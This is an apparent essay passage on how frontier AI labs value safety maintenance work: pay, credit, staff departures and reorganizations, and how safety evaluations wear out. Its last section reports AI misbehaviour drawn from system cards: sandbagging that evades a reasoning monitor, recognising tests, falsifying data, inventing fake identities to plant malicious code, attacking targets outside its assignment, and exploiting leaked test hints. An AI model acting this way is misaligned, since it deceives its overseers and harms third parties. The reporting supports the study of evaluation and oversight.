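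Participants distinguished sharply between designing models and preparing the data that models learn from. Data work was slow, hard to track and little recognized, and AI developers tended to see it as "operational", while a better model could lead to a publication, citations and a new job. The paper's title quotes a participant who worked on healthcare AI in India.

Neglected data caused trouble later. For example, models trained on clean images to recognize eye disease failed in use when images had small specks of dust. A system for spotting traffic violations could stop working if the weather moved a camera. Sambasivan and colleagues call such chains of problems "data cascades", and 92% of their participants had experienced at least one. The slowest took two or three years to appear.

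Checking whether a camera has moved is clearly maintenance, but much of the other data work in the study was building new datasets. The study also can't show that low prestige caused the bad data. Nearly three-quarters of participants had to collect data from scratch, and many felt unprepared, so the data could have been bad even if the work had been prestigious.

Developers of newer systems have more kinds of data to check, including text and scores generated by other models. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) examines how practitioners judge the quality of such data, but not whether checking it leads to promotion.

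### Ethics work before the chatbot boom

People who check AI products for bias and other harms often call their field "responsible AI". In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 of them at 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven did the work voluntarily, on top of their official jobs. One participant said many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use.

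Some participants also said their employers rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not the problem needed them. That would put maintenance at a disadvantage, since the best repair is often simple. For example, OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o's flattery was a change to the system prompt.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, explains in more detail how launches affected careers, drawing on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product managers controlled a project's time and money, and senior executives set its launch date. Companies judged employees by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. Someone who delayed a launch to investigate a possible harm could therefore hurt their chances of promotion.

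Ethics workers tried to produce numbers of their own, but it was hard to put a figure on a harm that hadn't happened. One former intern had to look for evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it, but he never saw any that was strong enough. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing. Frequent reorganizations particularly hurt ethics workers, who had little formal authority and relied on people they knew in other teams.

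Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director who saw no need to consult his company's fairness team. He said that each product team had its own standards and reviewed its own launches. Defenders of integration make much the same argument about frontier labs. The director added that problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticized the company in public for racial bias in its algorithms.

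Neither study used a random sample. Rakova and colleagues found participants through other participants, and Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Some of those who declined cited nondisclosure agreements. The people who talked may have been unusually frustrated, but the most frustrated may have been the most afraid to talk, so it's hard to know which way the samples are biased.

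### What has changed since

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Companies often assigned engineers to core models first, and some employees avoided responsible AI because other projects had more resources.

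The review also found improvement. Studies since 2023 have described specialized jobs and routine fairness tests, whereas earlier ones found volunteers and improvisation. At some companies, good documentation for continuous model evaluation now counts toward an employee's performance targets. Rakova's volunteers lacked almost exactly this kind of recognition, so their experience in 2019 may no longer be typical.

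The figure of 120 studies is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the 161 studies relied on interviews, usually with a few dozen people at most, and those people had a stake in the work they described. If such people tend to overstate how badly others treat them, more studies of this kind won't correct the error. A survey asking engineers on model-training teams which colleagues they admire would be a better check.

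Red-teaming is closer to what evaluation staff do at a frontier lab. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or similar work. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of experience. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced a defending team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

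Testing usually began after the developers had finished the software, when acting on a finding was expensive. One red-teamer said his boss hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win, because it would save a lot of trouble. At another company, managers gradually moved women into reviewing AI-generated pornography after men complained or quit, thinking women were more likely to stay.

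These accounts of low standing come from a small sample that includes university researchers and interns, and conditions at Anthropic or OpenAI may be quite different. But American labs do use outside workers for some similar tasks. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teaming with other jobs that carry similar risks to mental health, and concludes that contract work, limited health benefits and secrecy make it harder to protect people in these jobs. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Kenyan workers who label disturbing images for AI systems wrote to President Biden in May 2024 that they earned less than $2 an hour. Their letter named OpenAI and Meta. Salary comparisons among a lab's own employees leave such workers out.

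### Advertised pay

Anthropic is the best case for comparison because it has advertised jobs in both model training and enforcement. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* gives its pay range for a pre-training engineer or scientist. The maintenance figures come from Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst*, a job running safety evaluations, and from two jobs posted on July 10, 2026, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026). Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a similar job on violence and extremism. The OpenAI figure comes from Axios' *Help wanted*, published in July 2026.

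| Job | Kind of work | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training engineer or scientist, Anthropic | Model training | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Biological and chemical risk researcher, OpenAI | Safety research | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Violence and extremism analyst, Anthropic | Enforcement | $285,000–$330,000 |
| Cyber harm analyst, Anthropic | Enforcement | $285,000 |
| Safety evaluations analyst, Anthropic | Evaluation | $230,000–$270,000 |
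| Child safety analyst, Anthropic | Enforcement | $245,000 |

At the midpoint of each range, the pre-training job pays 2.4 times as much as the evaluation job. Some of that difference may reflect seniority, because Anthropic's pre-training range covers several levels of experience. But the lowest pre-training salary is $20,000 above the highest salary for any of the four analysts. Seniority can't explain the whole gap unless Anthropic hires only very senior people to train models.

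The pay ranges also differ in width. A pre-training engineer at the top of the range earns more than twice as much as one at the bottom, while an evaluation analyst at the top earns only 17% more. An analyst who wants a much larger salary would apparently have to change jobs, and the lab would then lose what that person knew about its tests.

These gaps don't necessarily measure respect. Anthropic set the cyber harm salary $40,000 above the child safety salary on the same day, probably because security specialists can earn more elsewhere, not because it cares less about children. Scarcity could explain much of the pre-training premium too. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist recalls an AI technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model.

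Scarce workers can still have standing, if standing includes influence over decisions. The same investor points out that when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave together and got him back. A lab has to take such a threat seriously when it can't replace the people making it. Enforcement analysts probably couldn't have done the same on their own.

The advertised figures leave out stock, which Anthropic offers on top of salary for its *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* job. Technology companies usually give senior employees and those with scarce skills more stock relative to their salaries, which can make the gap in total pay between jobs wider than the gap in salary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pre-training engineer receives $600,000 in salary and $600,000 in stock each year, while an evaluation analyst receives $250,000 in salary and $60,000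 in stock. The engineer's salary is 2.4 times the analyst's, but the engineer's total pay is almost four times as large.

Star researchers can command far higher pay. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*). One year of that package would pay about 250 evaluation analysts at Anthropic. The researcher had co-founded a startup that trained AI agents to use computers, so the offer is weak evidence about ordinary pay in model training, but it does show how much a lab will spend when it thinks one person could improve its next model. A similar offer to someone exceptionally good at catching fraud seems very unlikely.

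### Credit and promotion

Researchers will accept lower pay for recognition. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which industry research jobs that allowed publication paid roughly 20% less than comparable jobs that didn't. At that rate, a researcher who could earn $400,000 in a job without publication would give up $80,000 a year for the chance to publish. A lower salary can therefore go with higher standing. Enforcement analysts, however, can rarely publish how they catch people, and their advertised pay doesn't seem to make up for that restriction.

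Some author lists include maintenance staff. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits people by team. It lists the pre-training team first, but it also names the staff who handled trust and safety monitoring, under deployment. Anthropic's Claude 3 model card (2024) lists only the company as author, so it doesn't individually credit the people who trained or tested the model.

The timing of these documents is a bigger problem for maintenance than the order of the names. A lab publishes them when it launches a model, so they cover work done before the launch. If an analyst spends the next year keeping the model's filters current, there may be no later paper that names them.

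Public announcements also go mostly to launches. Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 its own announcement but described its new influence-operations test in a system card. Labs sometimes write about routine upkeep, as Anthropic did in its 2025 post about the Safeguards team, but such posts mostly describe how a team works and seldom describe what a particular person achieved.

Promotions would be the best evidence, because they show what managers reward when they have to choose. Ali's interviewees said that launches and headline metrics mattered most, and Rakova's interviewees said that performance reviews ignored their work. Frontier labs don't appear to publish their promotion criteria, and nobody seems to have run similar interviews inside one. A lab could answer much of the question by reporting how long analysts and model trainers wait, on average, for a promotion.

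### Research and operations

The evidence so far may fit the explanation that labs respect research more than operations better than the explanation that they respect capability work more than safety work. On that reading, alignment researchers and model designers both have high standing because they discover things, while enforcement analysts and data labelers have low standing because they keep things running.

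In Sambasivan's study, people treated data cleaning as a chore even though it makes models more capable, which is good evidence that people don't admire work just because it improves performance. Safety research, by contrast, can be prestigious. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, Anthropic hired him the same month to work on nearly the same problems, and Lazzaro suggested that a lab's commitment to safety was becoming a way to attract talent.

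The OpenAI researcher's salary is weak evidence for the same conclusion. That job can pay considerably more than any of the four analyst jobs at Anthropic, but its range starts below the top of the range for the violence and extremism analyst. The employers also differ. The table has no salaries for alignment or interpretability researchers at Anthropic, who would be a much better comparison, and none for policy staff.

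Some jobs don't fit either division. An advertisement from Anthropic (2026) describes post-training as work on capabilities, alignment and safety together, so nobody could sort the engineers who do it into capability and safety staff. Pre-training doesn't fit neatly into the research reading, because part of the job is operational. Anthropic wants its pre-training engineers, who can earn $850,000, to make sure that large models train "reliably, efficiently, and at scale".

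Red-teaming requires invention, since a known attack stops working once engineers fix the weakness, yet the red-teamers in Ren and colleagues' study had very little standing. This seems to be because they delivered bad news to more senior people shortly before a launch. The ethics workers Ali interviewed had a similar problem, although some of them were researchers.

Descriptions of a job's importance in advertisements can't settle the matter, because employers flatter applicants for most jobs. Anthropic writes in *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* that the training team's work "directly shapes the company's future", and it promises safety evaluation analysts a "central role" in *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations*.

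A better test would compare four people of similar experience at one lab: a model trainer, an alignment researcher, an enforcement analyst and an engineer who keeps the servers running. If the trainer and the researcher earned similar amounts and the other two earned much less, the premium would appear to be for research. If the server engineer earned nearly as much as the trainer, the premium would probably be for engineering skill, and operational work itself wouldn't be the reason for lower pay.

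The remedy would depend on which kind of work labs look down on. If it is safety in general, hiring famous alignment researchers might raise the standing of everyone who works on safety. If it is operations, those researchers could gain standing while the people who review flagged conversations gained none.

High standing as a researcher doesn't guarantee influence. OpenAI's executives turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips even though a celebrated co-founder led the team.

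## What the departures and reorganizations show

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024. Over the next two and a half years it closed, merged or rearranged several other safety groups, and many of their leaders left. Most of the people involved did work other than maintenance, so these events are weaker evidence about maintenance than critics often suggest by treating them as proof of neglect.

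### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company. He advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. His team included a group of economists until shortly before he left. He wrote that no frontier lab was ready, but he thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. He treated whether the labs would be ready in time as a separate question.

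Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes his reasons at length. He wanted more independence, and OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He had also already told the company's leaders much of what he thought they should do. None of these reasons is a complaint about staff or money. The article suggests he may have softened his criticism so that other safety-minded people would still apply to OpenAI, which is plausible but hard to check.

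OpenAI offered to support Brundage's work outside the company. It moved the economists under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and spread everyone else among other teams, which Brundage didn't name (Fortune, 2024). Some projects went to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was building to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity.

Mission Alignment lasted less than a year and a half. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and given Achiam the title of "chief futurist". *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article for a Chinese business news site, reports that OpenAI said the employees were still doing similar work. 吕 also writes that Achiam lost a right to review new products before launch because of the move. Losing such a right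 would matter a good deal for maintenance, but the article gives no source for the claim.

Achiam announced his resignation in July 2026. He gave no specific reason and said that people could now pursue the mission outside a frontier lab.

Mission Alignment took over some of AGI Readiness's projects, so it was at least partly that team's successor, though Gizmodo guessed that it succeeded Superalignment. Anyone who counts the closures of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment separately is therefore counting some of the same work twice.

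### Safety systems and ethics

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) lists his work as model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules during training. OpenAI has to repeat those capability tests for new models, so his department did at least some maintenance.

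In July 2026, Heidecke told staff he was leaving. OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen wanted to involve safety staff earlier in decisions, which explains the new reporting line but not why Heidecke left.

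Gizmodo points out that no direct evidence supports the harsher theory that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to release products faster. But Stan notes that the company had now put its safety organization under a research leader twice in less than two years. The first attempt presumably didn't solve the coordination problem.

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August 2026 after less than a year. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. It isn't clear why she left or who took over her work. If she was the only dedicated ethicist, her exit might have ended that work, whereas Mission Alignment's seven employees could continue theirs in other teams.

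### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team is the group on the list most relevant to maintenance. It tested models for catastrophic risks before release and kept the company's Preparedness Framework up to date. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set the team up in 2023. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reports that OpenAI moved him to a different research role in July 2024. Obsolete reports that another team took over his safety responsibilities and that OpenAI in effect gave that work lower priority.

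In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus stock. That is $110,000 more than the top salary in its advertisement for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, so the company was evidently willing to pay for someone senior. Dylan Scandinaro got the job in early 2026 and no longer had it by August.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper hasn't withdrawn its report.

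According to Constantin, nobody disputes that separate senior people are now responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree over whether the staff still form a team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its original story and now says, without giving a source, that Scandinaro's removal as head was the only change.

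Part of the dispute may be about the meaning of "disband". If four biologists kept running the same tests but began reporting to a head of biological risk instead of a head of preparedness, a reporter could say the team had been disbanded and the company could say it was intact. For maintenance, it matters more whether the tests still happen on time and whether the results can stop a launch.

OpenAI evidently continued the work in some form, since on August 18 it was still judging its Astra model against the framework's cybersecurity threshold. This doesn't show how many people were testing models or whether they had enough time.

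CTech, summarizing the Financial Times, says that staff described growing frustration and burnout, and quotes one source on "a bubbling sense of anxiety" about the company's focus. Exhausted testers would be a sign of under-resourced maintenance, but CTech doesn't say whether any of the complaints came from testers, and the company was going through many changes at once.

### Anthropic and other companies

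Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. His work had included developing defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and helping deploy them, which is close to maintenance. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is for people to let their values govern what they do. He wrote about values and pressure in general, and didn't claim that his team lacked people or chips.

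Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger stayed, so fear of extinction doesn't by itself explain why people leave. It also depends on whether they think working at a frontier lab reduces the danger.

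Other companies closed comparable teams earlier. In early 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which a reorganization had already cut from about 30 people to seven, but it kept a separate office of responsible AI. Meta broke up its responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to generative AI products. In January 2024, Wired reported that Google was splitting up a team that reviewed new projects against the company's AI principles. Most of its members went to trust and safety, a department that does maintenance.

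xAI had fewer people to lose. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of its already small safety team had left within weeks. One of them was its head of product safety, whose job would probably have included maintenance.

OpenAI appears on the list most often. This may be because it reorganizes more than its rivals, or because reporters follow it more closely and have more sources there.

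### What the teams did

| Event | Main work | Maintenance? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Policy advice, economic research | Little |
| Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Little |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Research on safeguards | Some |
| Heidecke and safety systems, July 2026 | Alignment, testing for dangerous capabilities | Some |
| Preparedness, July 2026 (disputed) | Testing for catastrophic risks | A large part |
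| Bakalar, August 2026 | Ethics | Probably little |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Research | Unclear |

Safety systems and Preparedness are the only OpenAI groups in the table that clearly did maintenance. OpenAI reorganized both in the same month, and their work continued. The reorganizations are some evidence that OpenAI has trouble deciding who should run maintenance, but little evidence that it has been shutting maintenance down.

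None of these events closed an enforcement team, such as the people who review flagged conversations. But news reports would probably miss such a cut, because reporters write about well-known researchers and a company can let a contract with an outside reviewing firm expire without announcing it. A lab could therefore lose half its reviewers and the loss would not appear in the table.

### Other reasons people leave

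Neglect is a plausible reason for some departures. For example, Jan Leike complained that his Superalignment team was short of computing power. But these departures have several other possible explanations, and a person may leave for more than one reason.

Strategy explains part of the turnover in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Sam Altman's deputy within about a month. Greg Brockman was rebuilding the leadership before the IPO to compete with Anthropic for business customers. One of Axios' sources called the exits an overdue removal of poorly performing leaders. Neglect of safety can't explain the chief revenue officer's departure, since selling to businesses was the company's priority.

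However, OpenAI recruited its new chief revenue officer from Wiz, a Google-owned cybersecurity company where he had been president, but filled the safety job from its own staff, with Jain as interim head. This is slight evidence that safety had lower priority, but Jain had led safety teams at OpenAI before, and by August 18 a spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", without "interim".

Several of the individual departures resulted from disagreements over strategy, which doubling the number of people who review flagged conversations would not have resolved. Coxon thought the frontier labs were acting irresponsibly, David Robinson rejected iterative deployment, and Brundage wanted to publish more freely.

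Growth can break up teams whatever a company's priorities. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 a year later, so more than half of its staff in late 2024 had been there for less than a year. A team of seven that once dealt directly with the chief executive may not fit into a company of that size. If growth is the main explanation, product and sales teams of similar age should have closed about as often, but nobody seems to have counted those closures.

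Personal wealth makes it easier to act on a disagreement. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2017 or 2021 may have shares valuable enough that they no longer need a salary, while a recent hire with the same doubts might stay. But wealth doesn't by itself explain why someone wants to leave, and the risk of losing it can also discourage them from criticizing the company. According to Obsolete, until May 2024 departing OpenAI staff who wanted to keep their vested shares had to sign lifetime agreements not to criticize the company. A polite farewell from before that date is therefore weak evidence that the person was satisfied.

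Outside offers are the remaining explanation. Leike moved to Anthropic. So did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work, though he soon moved again. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, went to Anthropic in early 2026. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, joined the startup Thinking Machines Lab. A safety researcher's move from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't change the total number of researchers at frontier labs. But accepting an offer can also be a sign of neglect, because a researcher with enough chips has less reason to leave for a rival that promises more.

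### How many people leave

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's new hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI's figure means about 18% of employees leave each year.

OpenAI's long-term safety researchers left much faster for a time. Fortune (2024) reported that about 16 of the roughly 30 who had worked on the risks of AGI remained by August 2024. Obsolete rounds this up to "more than half" of the group leaving within a few months, but 14 out of 30 is 47%. At 18% a year, only five or six would have left in a full year.

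So these researchers probably left well over twice as fast as OpenAI's staff in general. But the count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, and covers a small group in the months after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. It is good evidence of a crisis among people who worked on long-term risks. Nobody has published a departure rate for OpenAI's safety staff more broadly.

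Obsolete also looked up the OpenAI employees who had worked with Brundage on any of four papers from 2019 and 2020. Only five of the 29 still worked there in October 2024. At SignalFire's rate, about 11 would have remained after five years. The gap is less meaningful than it looks, because several of the 29 left together to found Anthropic and the list may count some people twice.

Neither figure covers enforcement analysts or the people who refresh safety tests. A lab could fill this gap by publishing yearly departure rates for safeguards staff, safety researchers and model trainers with similar experience. A finding that safeguards staff left twice as fast as the other two groups would be much more informative about maintenance than another prominent resignation.

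### How much a closure should change one's mind

A list of closures can easily mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all labs neglect safety and the other half merely reorganize often. Over some period, the probability that a lab closes a given safety team is 0.6 if it is neglectful and 0.4 if it just reorganizes often. An observer who doesn't know which type of lab she is watching starts at even odds.

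One closure multiplies the odds of neglect by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which raises its probability to 60%. Three independent closures multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, which gives 77%.

But closures at one company are rarely independent. The first may begin a reorganization that makes further closures likely in either type of lab. If each later closure has a probability of 0.8 in a neglectful lab and 0.75 in a reorganizing one, it multiplies the odds of neglect by only 1.07. After three closures, the observer should put the probability of neglect at 63%, barely higher than after one. OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 look linked in this way, as do the closures of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

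She should also count the teams a lab creates. Suppose a neglectful lab sets up a new safety team with probability 0.3 and a reorganizing lab with probability 0.5.

| What the observer sees | Odds of neglect multiplied by | Probability of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| One closure | 1.5 | 60% |
| Three independent closures | 3.4 | 77% |
| Three linked closures | 1.7 | 63% |
| One closure and one new team | 0.9 | 47% |
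| A closed team's tests go unrun for six months | 6 | 86% |

The last row is based on the assumption that tests go unrun with probability 0.6 in a neglectful lab and 0.1 in a reorganizing one. Finding unrun tests once would be stronger evidence of neglect than three independent closures, because a reorganizing lab often closes teams but seldom abandons their work. Reporters who want to know whether a lab neglects maintenance would therefore learn more by checking what happened to a team's tasks six months later.

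The example also overstates how strong closures are as evidence about maintenance, because it treats neglect of safety as a single thing. A lab that neglects enforcement may be hardly more likely than any other lab to close a policy research team, so the closure of AGI Readiness should barely change the odds that the lab neglects enforcement.

### What a lab loses when people leave

Departures can cause understaffing in maintenance as well as result from it. Suppose a lab takes three months to replace a specialist who runs safety tests, and the new person needs another three months to become useful. The team then loses half a year of one person's work with each departure. If 18% of the team leave each year, the rate across OpenAI, the team loses about 9% of its capacity. At 47%, the rate among the AGI safety researchers, it loses nearly a quarter, even though the lab fills every post and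 the budget never changes.

Some knowledge is hard to replace. A new tester can read the instructions for a test but may not know why a predecessor rejected an easier version, or which odd results turned out to be software errors. Labs can reduce this loss by documenting tests and having two people learn each one. Both precautions take time away from launches, so a lab in the capability trap would probably skip them.

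One departure can also lead to another. Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 to help set up safety policies and procedures for outside developers, work close to policy enforcement, and later did policy research with Brundage. She resigned about a month after he did, and said his exit and the end of the AGI Readiness team were part of the reason. Closing a team that did little maintenance can therefore affect maintenance indirectly, if someone who remembers how the company's procedures began leaves as a result.

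Changes of leadership do similar harm. Safety Systems had at least three heads between 2024 and 2026. Preparedness had at least two in less than three years, and OpenAI named no successor to Scandinaro in its August 2026 statement. A new head has to learn which warnings to take seriously and win the trust of the executives who can delay a launch. Even if every tester kept the same job, those executives might give less weight to a request for more time from someone a month into the role.

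Moving people can also help if it lets them catch faults earlier. Whether OpenAI gained or lost overall depends on how long its tests took before and after each change, and it hasn't published those times.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

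OpenAI said it had found that the safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak, who had dealt with the testing organization METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says OpenAI was still working out its policies at the time and that he tried to follow them. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them outside the company. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because the IT department had failed to remove access she no longer needed, and that she reported it within minutes.

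The dispute is about confidentiality. Neither side says OpenAI fired them to save money or that their teams were understaffed, so the dismissals are weak evidence about resources. They may be better evidence about whether people feel free to report problems. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. If Wang's account is right, she acted much like the aircraft carrier sailor who was commended for reporting his lost tool. But OpenAI says its investigation was thorough, and outsiders can't tell how serious the breaches were.

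Such fear would harm maintenance even in a well-funded team. A tester who finds an unexpected result may need help from an outside specialist. If she doesn't know what she may share, she might say nothing, and the fault might stay in the model. The three researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which would cost very little.

### Whether safety staff should stay

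The researchers published their letter on October 8. The same day, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging safety-minded employees to quit. The researchers gave nearly the opposite advice, asking former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

The case for leaving is strongest for people with little influence inside a lab. Their presence may make the lab look more responsible than it is, and they could speak more freely elsewhere. Researchers who are hard to replace also put pressure on a lab by quitting. Brundage left partly for the freedom to publish, and thought he would have more impact outside.

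His farewell message also gives reasons to stay. He wrote that OpenAI needed employees who cared about its mission, that each launch set a precedent, and that people usually overestimate the risk of raising concerns. Obsolete adds that because few laws govern frontier AI, the people involved in a lab's decisions may have a great deal of influence. If all the cautious people leave, less cautious people will make those decisions.

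Which argument is better depends partly on the job. An alignment researcher can continue the work at a university, a nonprofit or a government institute, though usually with fewer chips and less access to the newest models. An enforcement analyst has to work at the lab, because only the lab can read its users' conversations and close their accounts. If she leaves and nobody replaces her, fraud she would have caught may continue. Her resignation would also put less pressure on executives than a famous researcher's.

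Bengio's advice therefore fits researchers better than maintenance staff. An analyst who thinks her lab is reckless might still do more good by staying, unless her work helps keep a model in use that the lab should withdraw.

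## Whether safety tests keep pace with new models

There is a better public record of how labs update their safety tests than of how they enforce their policies, because labs often explain in their system cards which tests they have dropped and why. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists at least seven tests the company has retired and two more it may retire. A lab that replaces this many tests is clearly doing some upkeep, but it is harder to tell whether the replacements arrive in time.

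### How a test wears out

OpenAI dropped four of the seven tests because models had become too good at them. On a 100-question test, a model that fails one time in 100 has a 37% chance of a perfect score, and a model that fails one time in 1,000 has a 90% chance. Two models can therefore both score perfectly even if one fails ten times as often as the other, and the lab needs thousands more questions or harder ones to detect the difference.

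Test material also leaks into training data. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in turning each one into an attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. But on one task it couldn't exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published flaw it recalled, so its score reflects memory as well as skill.

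A model can also find answers during the test. After publishing its results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 11 cases in which the model had solved web-research problems in ways the test didn't intend. The company blocked the leaked material and ran those problems again. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, but it took a lot of checking to establish that the correction was small.

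Models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehavior wasn't substantial evidence either way.

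OpenAI also checked whether Astra could fail a test on purpose without getting caught. When OpenAI told it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it underperforms without being told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still counts the result among the most important things to know about the launch. The result makes a low score on a danger test harder to trust.

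Finally, a model can do something that no existing test covers. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, wrote a new simulated evaluation after models tried to plant malicious code in real open-source projects. In the simulation, Astra sometimes invented fake identities to get such code accepted. It attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. A test of how well a model writes exploits would have missed this behavior, and the institute knew to look for it only because of the earlier incidents.

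Better safety training can also make it harder to measure what a model knows, because a model that declines to answer may or may not know the answer. On one biology test, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but many of its wrong answers were refusals. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%.

### The work of replacing a test

TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, shows how much work can go into making a safety test. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps if a procedure came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each, and independent experts reviewed all 156. Another 12 experts took the test to give OpenAI a human baseline. Astra beat the threshold OpenAI had set from their scores, and the company now thinks the test may be close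 to losing its usefulness.

OpenAI doesn't say how many hours this took. If each question took four hours to write and two to review, and each of the 12 experts spent 20 hours on the test, the total would be about 1,200 hours, or $180,000 at $150 an hour. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, or roughly $180,000 every three minutes. Finding virologists who are available at short notice is probably a bigger problem than paying them.

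Repairing tests can also require new data. To replace biology tests it no longer trusted, OpenAI obtained unpublished experimental data, so that models couldn't have seen the answers. One of the retired tests asked a model to find which of five candidate proteins worked, without telling it that only one did. But the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true", and some versions of the model inferred this from it.

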